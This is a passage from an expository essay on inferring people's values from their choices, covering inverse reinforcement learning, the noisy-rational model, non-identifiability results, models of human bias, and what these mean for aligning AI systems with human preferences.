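| She tends to choose what she values more | 1 | 0 | 0.85 | 70% |
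| She tends to choose what she values less | −1 | 0 | −0.85 | 70% |
| She tends to choose what she values more, but the doughnut tempts her | 1 | 2 | −1.15 | 70% |

The last model adds a temptation term of 2 to the right-hand side of the formula, to represent a pull towards the doughnut that isn't part of its value to her. The difference in value must then be 0.85 − 2, or −1.15. All three models predict the same purchases, so watching her for another year would only make the 70 per cent figure more precise. But the first model implies that a friend buying her lunch should get the doughnut, while the other two imply that he should get the salad.

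Xing (2026) proves a general version of this in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*. For any values and any non-negative β, some set of default pulls towards one option or the other reproduces the observed choices exactly, so more data of the same kind can't identify the true values.

Suppose she can order lunch the evening before, and then she usually picks the salad. The natural explanation is that the doughnut tempts her less from a distance. But perhaps she really prefers doughnuts, and ordering ahead makes her choose what she thinks she ought to like. To decide between these explanations, the observer has to assume that one of the two situations shows her values better than the other.

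Even without temptation, the choices determine only β multiplied by the difference in value. If β were 2 instead of 1, the doughnut would be worth only 0.42 more. Researchers often handle this by choosing a number for β. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), which models how people interpret what others do to one another, sets β to 1 "for identifiability". That is harmless there because the aim is to predict observers' judgments rather than discover what anyone values.

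### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this preference would not rule out the theory that a shopper seeks out whatever she likes least, even though that sounds more complicated than buying what she likes.

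The observer is generously assumed to know everything the person would do in every possible situation. He has to explain this behaviour by the person's values and a "planner", which turns those values into actions and includes all her biases. An explanation is acceptable if the planner, given those values, produces exactly the observed behaviour.

The first result is that any values can be part of an acceptable explanation of a person's behaviour. The one-line proof pairs the chosen values with a planner that ignores values and always produces the behaviour observed. A machine that tried to help the person could therefore go badly wrong. Whatever it did, some set of values that fits the person's behaviour would make its conduct at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

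They then bring in simplicity, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the explanation. Three absurd explanations turn out to be very short:

- She values nothing, and her planner just does what she does.
- She values each action because it is the one she would take, and her planner picks the most valued action at every moment.
- She hates each action that she takes, and her planner picks the most hated one.

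Each of these absurd explanations can be written as a program by adding a few lines to a description of her behaviour. No acceptable explanation can be much shorter, because it must also generate her behaviour when run. So the absurd explanations are about as simple as an acceptable explanation can be.

The sensible explanation, the one most people who knew her would give, has a similar problem. If we reverse all its values, so that she dislikes whatever she liked before, and have the planner reverse them again before it starts planning, the explanation predicts the same behavior. The change takes only a line or two of code, so we can't use simplicity to decide whether she is fairly good at getting what she wants or fairly good at avoiding it.

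Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, although they argue for this without proving it. A sensible explanation has to specify how much of each choice is bias. In one experiment, people who had been thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers let those digits affect what they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to separate the effect of the digits on each price from the effect of liking the goods. People disagree about such things, which suggests that the answer isn't in the behaviour. But the main conclusion doesn't depend on this, because if the absurd explanations are about as short as possible, the sensible one can at best be about equally short.

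The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann admit that in some languages the sensible explanation would be the shortest. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stood for that explanation, but they would first have to know which explanation was sensible.

Another possible solution is to look inside the person's head. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice stays in. Perhaps she wants to win money and has worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or perhaps she is attracted to him, wants him to win, and has concluded from his manner that he will. The two explanations give her opposite values. If we could read the program running in her brain, we could see whether she used the cards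 or Bob's behaviour to estimate her chances. But we would first have to work out which part of the program represented the cards, which is again a problem of interpretation.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's claim that no "ought" follows from an "is". The comparison is a little misleading, since whether a woman likes doughnuts is a fact about her, even if we can't tell from her purchases. The comparison fits better when she wants both to eat the doughnut and to stick to her diet, and someone has to decide which desire a machine should serve.

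To break the tie, the observer needs an assumption about her values or her planning that doesn't come from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a "normative assumption". Assuming that β is positive rules out the second shopper in the table. To rule out the first or the third, the observer needs an assumption about temptation, such as that what she would order the evening before reflects her values. People must already share many assumptions like these, because they often agree about when somebody else is acting irrationally.

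### Mistakes that a bet can reveal

Economists have reached a similar result. *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2007) pointed out that even a perfectly rational person's choices can't show what makes her better off, because how happy she is with an option may depend on what else was available. A woman might buy candy in a shop that sells candy and apples, because resisting it would be unpleasant, and yet be happiest in a shop that sells only apples. Letting her choose between the shops wouldn't show which is better for her, since she might go to the one with candy to avoid admitting that she is weak. Armstrong and Mindermann get their result by varying the planner, while Kőszegi and Rabin keep the planner rational and vary the values.

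Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) are more hopeful, however, because they think a lot can be inferred from small, reasonable assumptions. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, they set out a three-step method. The researcher first assumes just enough about someone's preferences to infer her beliefs from her bets, then compares those beliefs with the true odds. If they differ, the researcher looks for a theory of the mistake that also explains her other choices.

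Their main example is the gambler's fallacy. A woman can choose between two bets on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | $120 | $90 | $105 |
| Second bet | $85 | $120 | $102.50 |

Before any flips, she takes the first bet. After three heads in a row, she takes the second. If a dollar is worth the same to her however the coin lands, she must now think tails is more likely. (If she wants the highest average payment, she must put the chance of tails above 35/65, or about 54 per cent.) After three tails, she makes the opposite mistake.

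Now suppose that the prizes are fruit and that, after three heads, she is offered two bets. One pays 4 apples if the coin lands heads and 4 oranges if it lands tails. The other pays 5 oranges for heads and 5 apples for tails. She chooses the first. An observer who assumed that she thought heads and tails equally likely would be baffled, since the second bet offers the same chance of each fruit and more of it. Once he knows that she expects tails, he can infer that she prefers oranges, because she gave up a piece of fruit for what she thought was a better chance of getting them. In Kőszegi and Rabin's terms, her behaviour reveals her preference even though it doesn't implement it.

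Someone could still insist that she has made no mistake and just enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads. Kőszegi and Rabin call such a taste "wacky". They prefer the gambler's fallacy as an explanation because it accounts for her choices of both money and fruit, whereas we could learn nothing from a taste for certain bets about whether she likes oranges.

The method works well for coin flips because the odds are known, but there are no such odds to compare with a person's enjoyment of a doughnut. Kőszegi and Rabin can extend it to people's predictions of their own choices, since these also turn out true or false. They cite a 2002 study in which long-term heroin addicts put a price on a future dose of a heroin substitute. Those who were craving a dose offered more than those who weren't, although the future situation was the same for both groups. This suggests that people misjudge how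 much they will want something later. The finding doesn't settle whether an addict is better off with what he wants while craving or what he wants when calm. Kőszegi and Rabin accept that in simple cases nobody can distinguish a person who naively expects to resist temptation from one who foresees it but hates to restrain herself.

Asking people what they think of their own choices can also help. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, gave people incentives to say which rules they wanted their decisions to follow, then had them choose between lotteries and showed them where they had broken those rules. Many changed their choices to follow the rules. In Slovic and Tversky's older study of the independence axiom, by contrast, people tended to keep their choices. A change of mind is evidence of a mistake only if a person's second thoughts represent her better than her first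 ones. That is usually a sensible assumption, but it is another one that the choices themselves can't establish.

### Where the rational planner resembles charity

Davidson's interpreter had to assume that a speaker was mostly right before working out what she meant. The observer in the shop sees only what the shopper buys, and knows neither what she values nor how she plans. He infers her values by assuming that she plans well. Like the interpreter, he has to make an assumption before he can use his evidence.

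The noisy-rational model makes two assumptions, one much stronger than the other. The first is that β is positive, which means that people's choices tend towards what they value. This is close to Davidson's claim that people with beliefs and desires must be largely coherent, and it is just as hard to give up. If everything a woman did defeated her supposed aims, we would doubt that she had those aims.

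The other assumption is that only what she values pushes her choices in a consistent direction. Nothing in Davidson's argument supports this. The model allows for random carelessness but not for systematic bias, so if most people lean towards one option, it treats that as a preference. It therefore applies the strictest of Thagard and Nisbett's grades of charity to every consistent pattern of behaviour.

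The assumption that people plan rationally differs from Davidson's principle of charity because an observer can give it up if he has another hypothesis about how people decide. Davidson thought that without charity an interpreter could find no beliefs or desires at all. But Kőszegi and Rabin infer that the woman prefers oranges by dropping the assumption that she reasons correctly about coins.

The noisy-rational model also places no limits on what people value, whereas Dennett's interpreter assumes that they want what they ought to want. The model is consistent with a shopper buying salads because she collects the lids. An observer can add limits, and Kőszegi and Rabin recommend using common sense in extreme cases. If someone always chooses cake over a painful death, her choices alone don't rule out that she would be happiest if death were her only option, but it is safe to assume that she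 wouldn't be.

### How far wrong do the values go?

All these models of the person are false to some degree. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that researchers will realistically never eliminate the ambiguity or the false assumptions, except perhaps in very narrow domains. The practical question is how much harm a false model does.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors each standard model can tolerate, assuming unlimited data. The inferred values pass their weaker test if the best plans under them are the same as under the true values, and pass their stronger test if the ranking of all possible plans is also the same.

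| What is false | Best plans still right? | Full ranking still right? |
|---|---|---|
| The model assumes perfect choices, but the person is not perfect | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| The noisy-rational model has the wrong β | Yes | Yes |
| The person does not fit the noisy-rational formula, but her best action is always her most frequent one | Yes | No guarantee |
| The model is wrong about how much she discounts the future, or about how her actions affect the world | No guarantee | No guarantee |

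The noisy-rational model is therefore much safer than a model of perfect choice. But the third row doesn't cover the tempted shopper, who picks the worse option more often than the better one.

The result about discounting surprised Skalse and Abate, because researchers often pick a discount rate rather arbitrarily. Suppose a man can't decide between an hour of television tonight and feeling rested tomorrow. If he values tomorrow's pleasures half as much as today's, feeling rested must be worth two hours of television to him. An observer who thinks he values them nine-tenths as much will conclude that feeling rested is worth only 1.1 hours. An observer who plans the man's weekend on that basis will trade a good night's rest for an hour and a half of television, which the man wouldn't want.

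These results are strict, since they count any change in the best plan as a failure. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) addresses the more practical question of whether a small error in the model leads to a proportionally small error in the values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had found that it does in some cases but not in others. They proved that a model can be almost exactly right about a person in every situation and still lead to values that are very wrong. But their proof uses a contrived example, in which the person departs from the model only in the actions that the observer sees.

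For better-behaved people they proved something reassuring:

$$\text{average squared error in the values} \;\le\; \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average error in the model}$$

Here $c$ is larger when choices depend more sharply on values. The condition for this result rules out certain reversals. For example, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more valuable to her must never lead her to prefer vanilla. Most natural biases seem to satisfy the condition, though Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where it fails.

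Hong and colleagues also tested the idea with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer where the pad was from how people flew. The players didn't allow properly for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed they were expert pilots would tend to infer the wrong location. The error shrank steadily as the researchers made the observer's model of the players more realistic.

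This is good evidence that better models of people lead to better estimates of what they want, but an observer can't use it to judge how good his own model is. Hong and colleagues measure a model's error by what it predicts *given the person's true values*. If the doughnut is really worth 1.15 less than the salad, the plain noisy-rational model predicts that the woman will buy it 24 per cent of the time, but she buys it 70 per cent of the time. The observer can't see this large error because he doesn't know her true values. He instead infers that the doughnut is worth 0.85 more than the salad, which fits her choices perfectly. Hong and colleagues set this problem aside by explicitly assuming that the data determine a single set of values.

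Language models raise a further difficulty, because some differences between answers are much easier to notice than others. Xing gives an example with three answers, of which A is the best, B the second best and C the worst. With small numbers put in, it looks like this:

| Comparison | True difference in value | People who choose the better answer | Logarithm of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 1 | 52.5% | 0.1 |
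| A with C | 2 | 52.5% | 0.1 |
| B with C | 1 | 62.2% | 0.5 |

The majority is right every time. But the noisy-rational formula gives each answer a single score, and the best fit is about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C, which puts B, the second-best answer, first. This happens because the formula treats an obvious difference between answers as a large one.

To see whether real votes show signs of this, Xing examined 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two language models. Giving each model a single score could not fully account for the votes. About 4.2 per cent of the pattern was circular, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, compared with 2.5 per cent expected by chance. The excess is small, and it might exist only because the site pools voters who want different things. Xing also found a possible remedy in an experiment where 25 people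 judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times could therefore help to distinguish answers that are nearly equal in quality from answers whose differences are hard to see.

Inferring values this way can do severe damage when people's errors are all in the same direction. Horter and colleagues took thousands of questions designed to provoke biases such as anchoring, and paired the right answer to each with a typical biased one. They then simulated people who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. After training on these preferences, a language model's rate of choosing the right answer fell from 42.4 per cent to about 1.7 per cent. The drop was so steep because training pushes a model towards whichever answer scores higher, so the model almost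 always chose the answer that the simulated people preferred only three-quarters of the time. Other fixed values of β did no better, as expected from Skalse and Abate's result that a wrong β leaves the ranking unchanged. Horter and colleagues could measure the damage because every question had a known right answer. When they lowered β only for the comparisons that another language model had flagged as probably biased, the trained model was right 67.6 per cent of the time.

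## Can a model of human error replace the assumption of rationality?

Horter and colleagues improved their language model by giving less weight to choices that looked biased. But a biased choice can be informative if an observer knows how the person came to make it. Researchers have therefore tried to model people's errors instead of assuming that people plan well.

### Building in known biases

The simplest approach is to write particular biases into the model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) did this for false beliefs and impatience. Many people would rather have $100 now than $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their minds and take the $100.

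A formula known as hyperbolic discounting reproduces this reversal:

$$\text{value now} = \frac{\text{value on arrival}}{1 + kd}$$

Here $d$ is the delay and $k$ is the person's impatience. The formula can also explain the shopper who buys doughnuts at the counter but picks the salad when she orders ahead. Suppose she enjoys the doughnut while she eats it but feels ill an hour later, while most of the benefit of the salad comes afterwards. If we measure delays in hours and set $k$ to 1, her values might look like this:

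| | Doughnut | Salad |
|---|---|---|
| While she eats | 8 | 1 |
| An hour later | −6 | 6 |
| Total without discounting | 2 | 7 |
| Value to her at the counter | 5 | 4 |
| Value to her five hours earlier | 0.5 | 1.0 |

At the counter, she prefers the doughnut. Five hours earlier, the pleasure and the illness are both far off, so she discounts them by similar amounts and prefers the salad.

Some people foresee this change of mind and others don't. In one example from Evans and colleagues, a walker looking for lunch takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Another walker takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Their program used Bayes' rule to work out which of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and foresight best explained a walk.

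The researchers then gave the program three walks by one person, who went to the doughnut shop twice and took the long way to the café once. The program estimated a 59 per cent probability that she preferred the café. A model without impatience inferred that she preferred doughnuts, and had to treat the detour as a random slip. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, a bare majority (54 per cent) thought she preferred the café. The walker was imaginary, so there was no real preference to check these answers against, and the result shows at most that the program's inferences resemble people's.

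The detour would also make sense if the walker had been heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it was closed. Some people gave this explanation, and the program rated it as likely too. Adding biases to a model helps it recognise mistakes, but also gives it more ways to explain the same behaviour.

This approach keeps the ideal planner as its standard of rationality and adds a list of exceptions. Whoever writes the list decides what counts as a mistake. In the shopper's case, the model would treat the totals of 2 and 7 as her real preferences and her impatience as a bias. Someone who thinks the present deserves extra weight would interpret the same purchases differently.

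### What a known mistake reveals

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that an observer often learns more from people who plan imperfectly than from people who plan perfectly. In one of their simulations, a driver merges into traffic. A driver who plans well ahead merges between two other cars whether or not he cares about speed, because that is the best plan either way. A short-sighted driver does the same if he doesn't care much about speed, but if he cares a lot, he goes off the road to overtake the car in front. An observer who knows that a driver is short-sighted can therefore tell from how he merges whether he cares much about speed.

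Each simulated driver had one of four sets of priorities. Watching a driver who planned three steps ahead removed about half of the observer's uncertainty about which set the driver had. Watching one who planned five steps ahead removed about 40 per cent of it, and watching one who planned seven steps ahead removed almost none.

Random slips can be informative too. If a woman always chooses tea over coffee, we know which she prefers but not by how much. If she follows the noisy-rational formula and we know β is 1, choosing tea 73 per cent of the time means it is worth about 1 more to her than coffee, and choosing it 88 per cent of the time means about 2 more.

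These benefits depend on knowing what kind of mistake the person makes. When Chan and colleagues applied the noisy-rational model to simulated people with other biases, the results could be worse than if the observer had never watched them. For example, a short-sighted walker may settle for a small reward nearby because he doesn't notice a larger one further away. An observer using the model would infer that he values the two rewards about equally. But an observer who knew the kind of bias, even without knowing its strength, often did much better than one using the noisy-rational model.

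### Learning the biases from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to make a program learn human biases, because nobody has a complete list of them. Their example is a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work. An observer who blamed her lateness on impatience might conclude that she enjoys long nights of writing, and a machine that acted on this conclusion might delete her draft so that she could write it again.

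Since any values can be made to fit a person's behaviour, Shah and colleagues had to assume something about how she plans. They assumed that she plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that she plans nearly perfectly or that the observer already knows what she wants in some of the tasks.

They tested the idea on simulated walkers looking for rewards on a grid. The twelve kinds of walker included perfect planners, impatient ones and overconfident ones, and some kinds also made random slips. A neural network both learned how each kind planned and inferred where the rewards were. Its score was the share of the available reward that someone would collect by relying on its inferences.

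| How the observer modelled the walker | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67% |
| Assumed the noisy-rational model | 80% |
| Learned from tasks where the walker's goals were known | 90% |
| Learned, starting from a perfect planner | 86% |
| Learned, without that starting point | 3% |

Learning the biases helped, but the network was an imprecise planner. With a perfect walker, it scored about 87 per cent, while an exact calculation that assumed a perfect walker scored 98 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that the imprecision lowered the score more than learning the biases raised it. But that comparison covers only perfect walkers. The exact calculation did badly with several of the walkers who made random slips, and it averaged only 72 per cent over all twelve kinds of walker. Better networks would reduce the imprecision, but the assumptions would still be necessary.

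The last row of the table shows why. Without a perfect planner to start from, the network learned almost nothing about what the walkers wanted, but it predicted their steps best. On new grids, it predicted 72 per cent of a perfect walker's steps, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started from a perfect planner. The latter version, which was better at inferring what the walkers wanted, followed Dennett's milder advice to start from perfect rationality and then make allowances.

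The more recent *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* assumes that a person may begin badly but improves with practice. In one version of this assumption, her average loss compared with the best way of acting shrinks towards zero. In the other, she gradually comes to fit the noisy-rational model. The paper proves that some methods can infer her preferences reliably, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible. The assumption suits a beginner at chess better than a gambler who never stops believing that black is due after five reds.

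### Counting the cost of thinking

Some psychologists, including Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, think that many apparent errors result from sensible ways of saving effort. On their view, called resource rationality, a person reasons well if she uses the strategy whose expected benefit most exceeds the time and mental effort it takes.

The man who drove across town for petrol lost a little over a euro because he forgot to count the fuel. If the calculation would have taken ten seconds, doing it would have earned him more than 360 euros an hour, but he didn't know in advance that it would matter. If only one such calculation in a hundred saves him a euro, doing them all would earn him about 3.60 euros an hour, and he might reasonably not bother.

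The verdict therefore depends on how much effort thinking takes and how often it is worthwhile. If a defender of human rationality can choose these values after seeing the mistake, he can excuse almost any mistake, just as he could in the taxicab problem by choosing the prior, so he needs independent evidence of people's limits.

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, tried to infer those limits and people's goals together. They imagine someone in a maze who goes to an orange star rather than a blue one when both are easy to find, but goes to the blue one when the route to the orange one is hard to work out. The noisy-rational model can't explain this change if the routes are equally good, because it doesn't account for how hard a route is to find. Their model assumes that a person looks a limited number of steps ahead and then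 chooses. The observer can test many possible limits with little extra computation, because a search ten steps deep includes all the shallower ones.

In simulated mazes, the model predicted 44 per cent of moves, compared with 20 per cent for the noisy-rational model. With real people, it gained almost nothing. In a game where one player describes a colour so that another can pick it out, it identified the right colour 84.0 per cent of the time when players were grouped by skill, compared with 83.9 per cent for the noisy-rational model. In chess, it predicted about 44.2 per cent of moves, compared with 43.8 per cent for an established alternative. The limits it inferred were still sensible, since stronger players and players with more time appeared to think further ahead. But in the chess test, Jacob and colleagues assumed that everyone wanted to win, so a father letting his daughter win would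 have looked like someone who couldn't think ahead.

Resource rationality gives up the ideal of perfect choices but keeps the idea that people maximise something. Gigerenzer objects to this kind of theory because working out how much thinking is worthwhile can be harder than solving the original problem. Its defenders can reply that people don't have to work it out, since evolution or practice may have given them good habits. That is plausible for decisions people make often, but less so for rare ones, such as choosing a pension.

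### Predicting people without explaining them

Large models of human choice do not need a theory of planning. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 to predict people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. They wrote out the experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and called the resulting model Centaur.

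They then tested it on people who were not in the training data. Centaur assigned a geometric mean probability of about 64 per cent to the choices people actually made, compared with 57 per cent for specialised psychological models and 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training. Centaur also predicted answers to logical reasoning problems better than Llama did, although Binz and colleagues had deliberately left such problems out of the training data.

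Predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving like them. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out that a model that expects people to repeat their last choice can predict fairly well. They had Centaur play a game with two slot machines, one paying out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. After 50 rounds, the odds were swapped. People switch machines within several rounds of such a change, but Centaur switched only weakly, and in some runs it never did. In another game, people explore more when they have more rounds left. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur didn't, although Binz and colleagues had reported that it explored much as people do in that game.

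Centaur may also rely on patterns in the answers rather than on the problems themselves. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions in four experiments with an order always to answer "J". Centaur's predictions got worse but were still better than the specialised models'. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur is a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition.

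Even a perfect version of Centaur would have a more basic limitation as a guide to what people value, because it predicts their next choice without separately estimating what they want. Evans and colleagues describe someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict every cigarette this person smokes without identifying the wish to quit.

Researchers might instead ask an ordinary language model what people want, but its answers may also assume that people are rational. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked several models to predict how people would choose in nearly 10,000 gambling problems. When GPT-4o, a model from 2024, reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with choosing the gamble that pays more on average, while people's actual choices correlated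 at only 0.48. The choices GPT-4o predicted for monkeys were less rational and closer to what people actually chose.

Liu and colleagues also asked the models to infer what someone liked from her choices. For example, if she chooses one sweet over two others together, she probably likes it a lot. GPT-4o ranked such clues almost exactly as people had in an earlier experiment (a correlation of 0.97), and people's rankings closely matched those of a model that assumes noisy rationality. So people interpret one another charitably too, and a language model that mistook someone's biases for her preferences could seem sensible to the people checking it. The same problem affects the test with the walker and the café, which used people's judgments as its standard.

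Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, but much of the newer research tests the models' own choices rather than their predictions about people. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models that reason before answering maximise expected gains unless their instructions set another goal. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models answer questions about preferences more as people do, but often answer questions about beliefs rationally. Predicting people's choices between gambles may not require a large model. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) predicted them fairly well, with a correlation above 0.75, using a formula with four adjustable numbers based on Kahneman and Tversky's theory of how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities.

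### Is there a rational self beneath the errors?

Most of these models, apart from Centaur, assume that people have stable values and that something distorts how they act on them. The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this assumption in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), arguing that behavioural economists imagine a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent.

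Suppose a man in a cafeteria takes cake when cake comes first on the counter and fruit when fruit does. Economists who want to help him often ask what he would choose with full information, unlimited attention and complete self-control. But he may already know all he needs to about cake and fruit. Better reasoning would show him how to satisfy his desires, but if the desires themselves change with the display, it wouldn't show him which of them, if either, is the true one.

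This objection is strong when it concerns tastes and temptations but much weaker when it concerns false beliefs. The shopper's total of 7 for the salad is the kind of hidden value that the three economists doubt. But the walker who heads for a closed noodle shop is mistaken whatever he likes to eat, and so is the woman in Kőszegi and Rabin's example who expects tails after three heads.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct people's choices for mistakes without believing in an inner rational agent. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel had already proposed a method that doesn't need one. They count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. This test doesn't rank cake against fruit for the man in the cafeteria, but it may rank both above an empty plate. It also can't rank many other pairs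 of options, including the doughnut and the salad. Researchers can fill some of these gaps by ignoring choices that people made when they were confused, but then they have to decide which choices those were.

Sugden would rather give people the opportunity to get whatever they turn out to want. A cafeteria can do this by offering both desserts, but a friend who has to bring back one lunch can't, and neither can a machine that acts on someone's behalf.

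In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues questioned whether machines should aim to satisfy preferences at all. They argued that people form preferences from deeper values, which may have no common scale. For example, a woman may be unable to rank a job abroad against living near her mother. A slightly higher salary may not settle the matter, as it would if she valued the two equally. The noisy-rational model can't represent this, because it gives every option a single number. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their role, much as doctors do, and that the people affected should agree on those standards.

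This would rule out some harmful ways of pleasing people. But a doctor who follows every professional standard still has to find out whether a patient would rather live longer or have less pain. The people who agree on the standards can also make mistakes.

### Regret, second thoughts and stated goals

An observer can use evidence beyond the choice itself to tell a mistake from a value. The smoker's regret is a reason to think she is giving in to temptation rather than doing what she values. But people also regret good decisions that turned out badly. A traveller may regret buying insurance after a trip on which nothing went wrong, although she was right to buy it. And people don't regret mistakes they never discover. A patient who recovers slowly after the wrong treatment may be grateful to his doctor.

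Another kind of evidence is whether someone stands by her choice after hearing why it might be a mistake. Kahneman and Tversky's squash players accepted the explanation of their error at once. This test works best when the explanation points out a fact the person had overlooked. It is less reliable for temptation, because the questioner obviously thinks the shopper should have had the salad, and she may agree only for that reason. Someone may also endorse a choice for reasons that no longer hold, as the students in Ross and colleagues' study kept their opinions of themselves after the debriefing.

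People can also say what their goals are. The shopper might mention that she is on a diet, which would be hard to tell from her purchases. But people often claim the goals they think they ought to have, and they don't always know why they act as they do. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but none gave its position as a reason.

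Chan and colleagues used simulated people partly because of this problem. An experimenter who asks people about their goals has to assume something about how they answer, just as an observer has to assume something about how they choose. If the assumption is wrong, the experimenter will misjudge what people want and may never find out.

Several kinds of evidence can still be better than one if they go wrong for different reasons. Suppose that regret and stated goals each point to what a person really values 80 per cent of the time, that their errors are unrelated, and that the observer starts with no opinion. If both favour the salad, the probability that the shopper values it more is

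$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.94$$

But perhaps she both regrets the doughnuts and says she wants to eat less sugar because her family taught her to be ashamed of eating sweets. In that case the second piece of evidence adds nothing to the first, and the probability is still 80 per cent. To know which figure to use, the observer would have to find out where her regret comes from.
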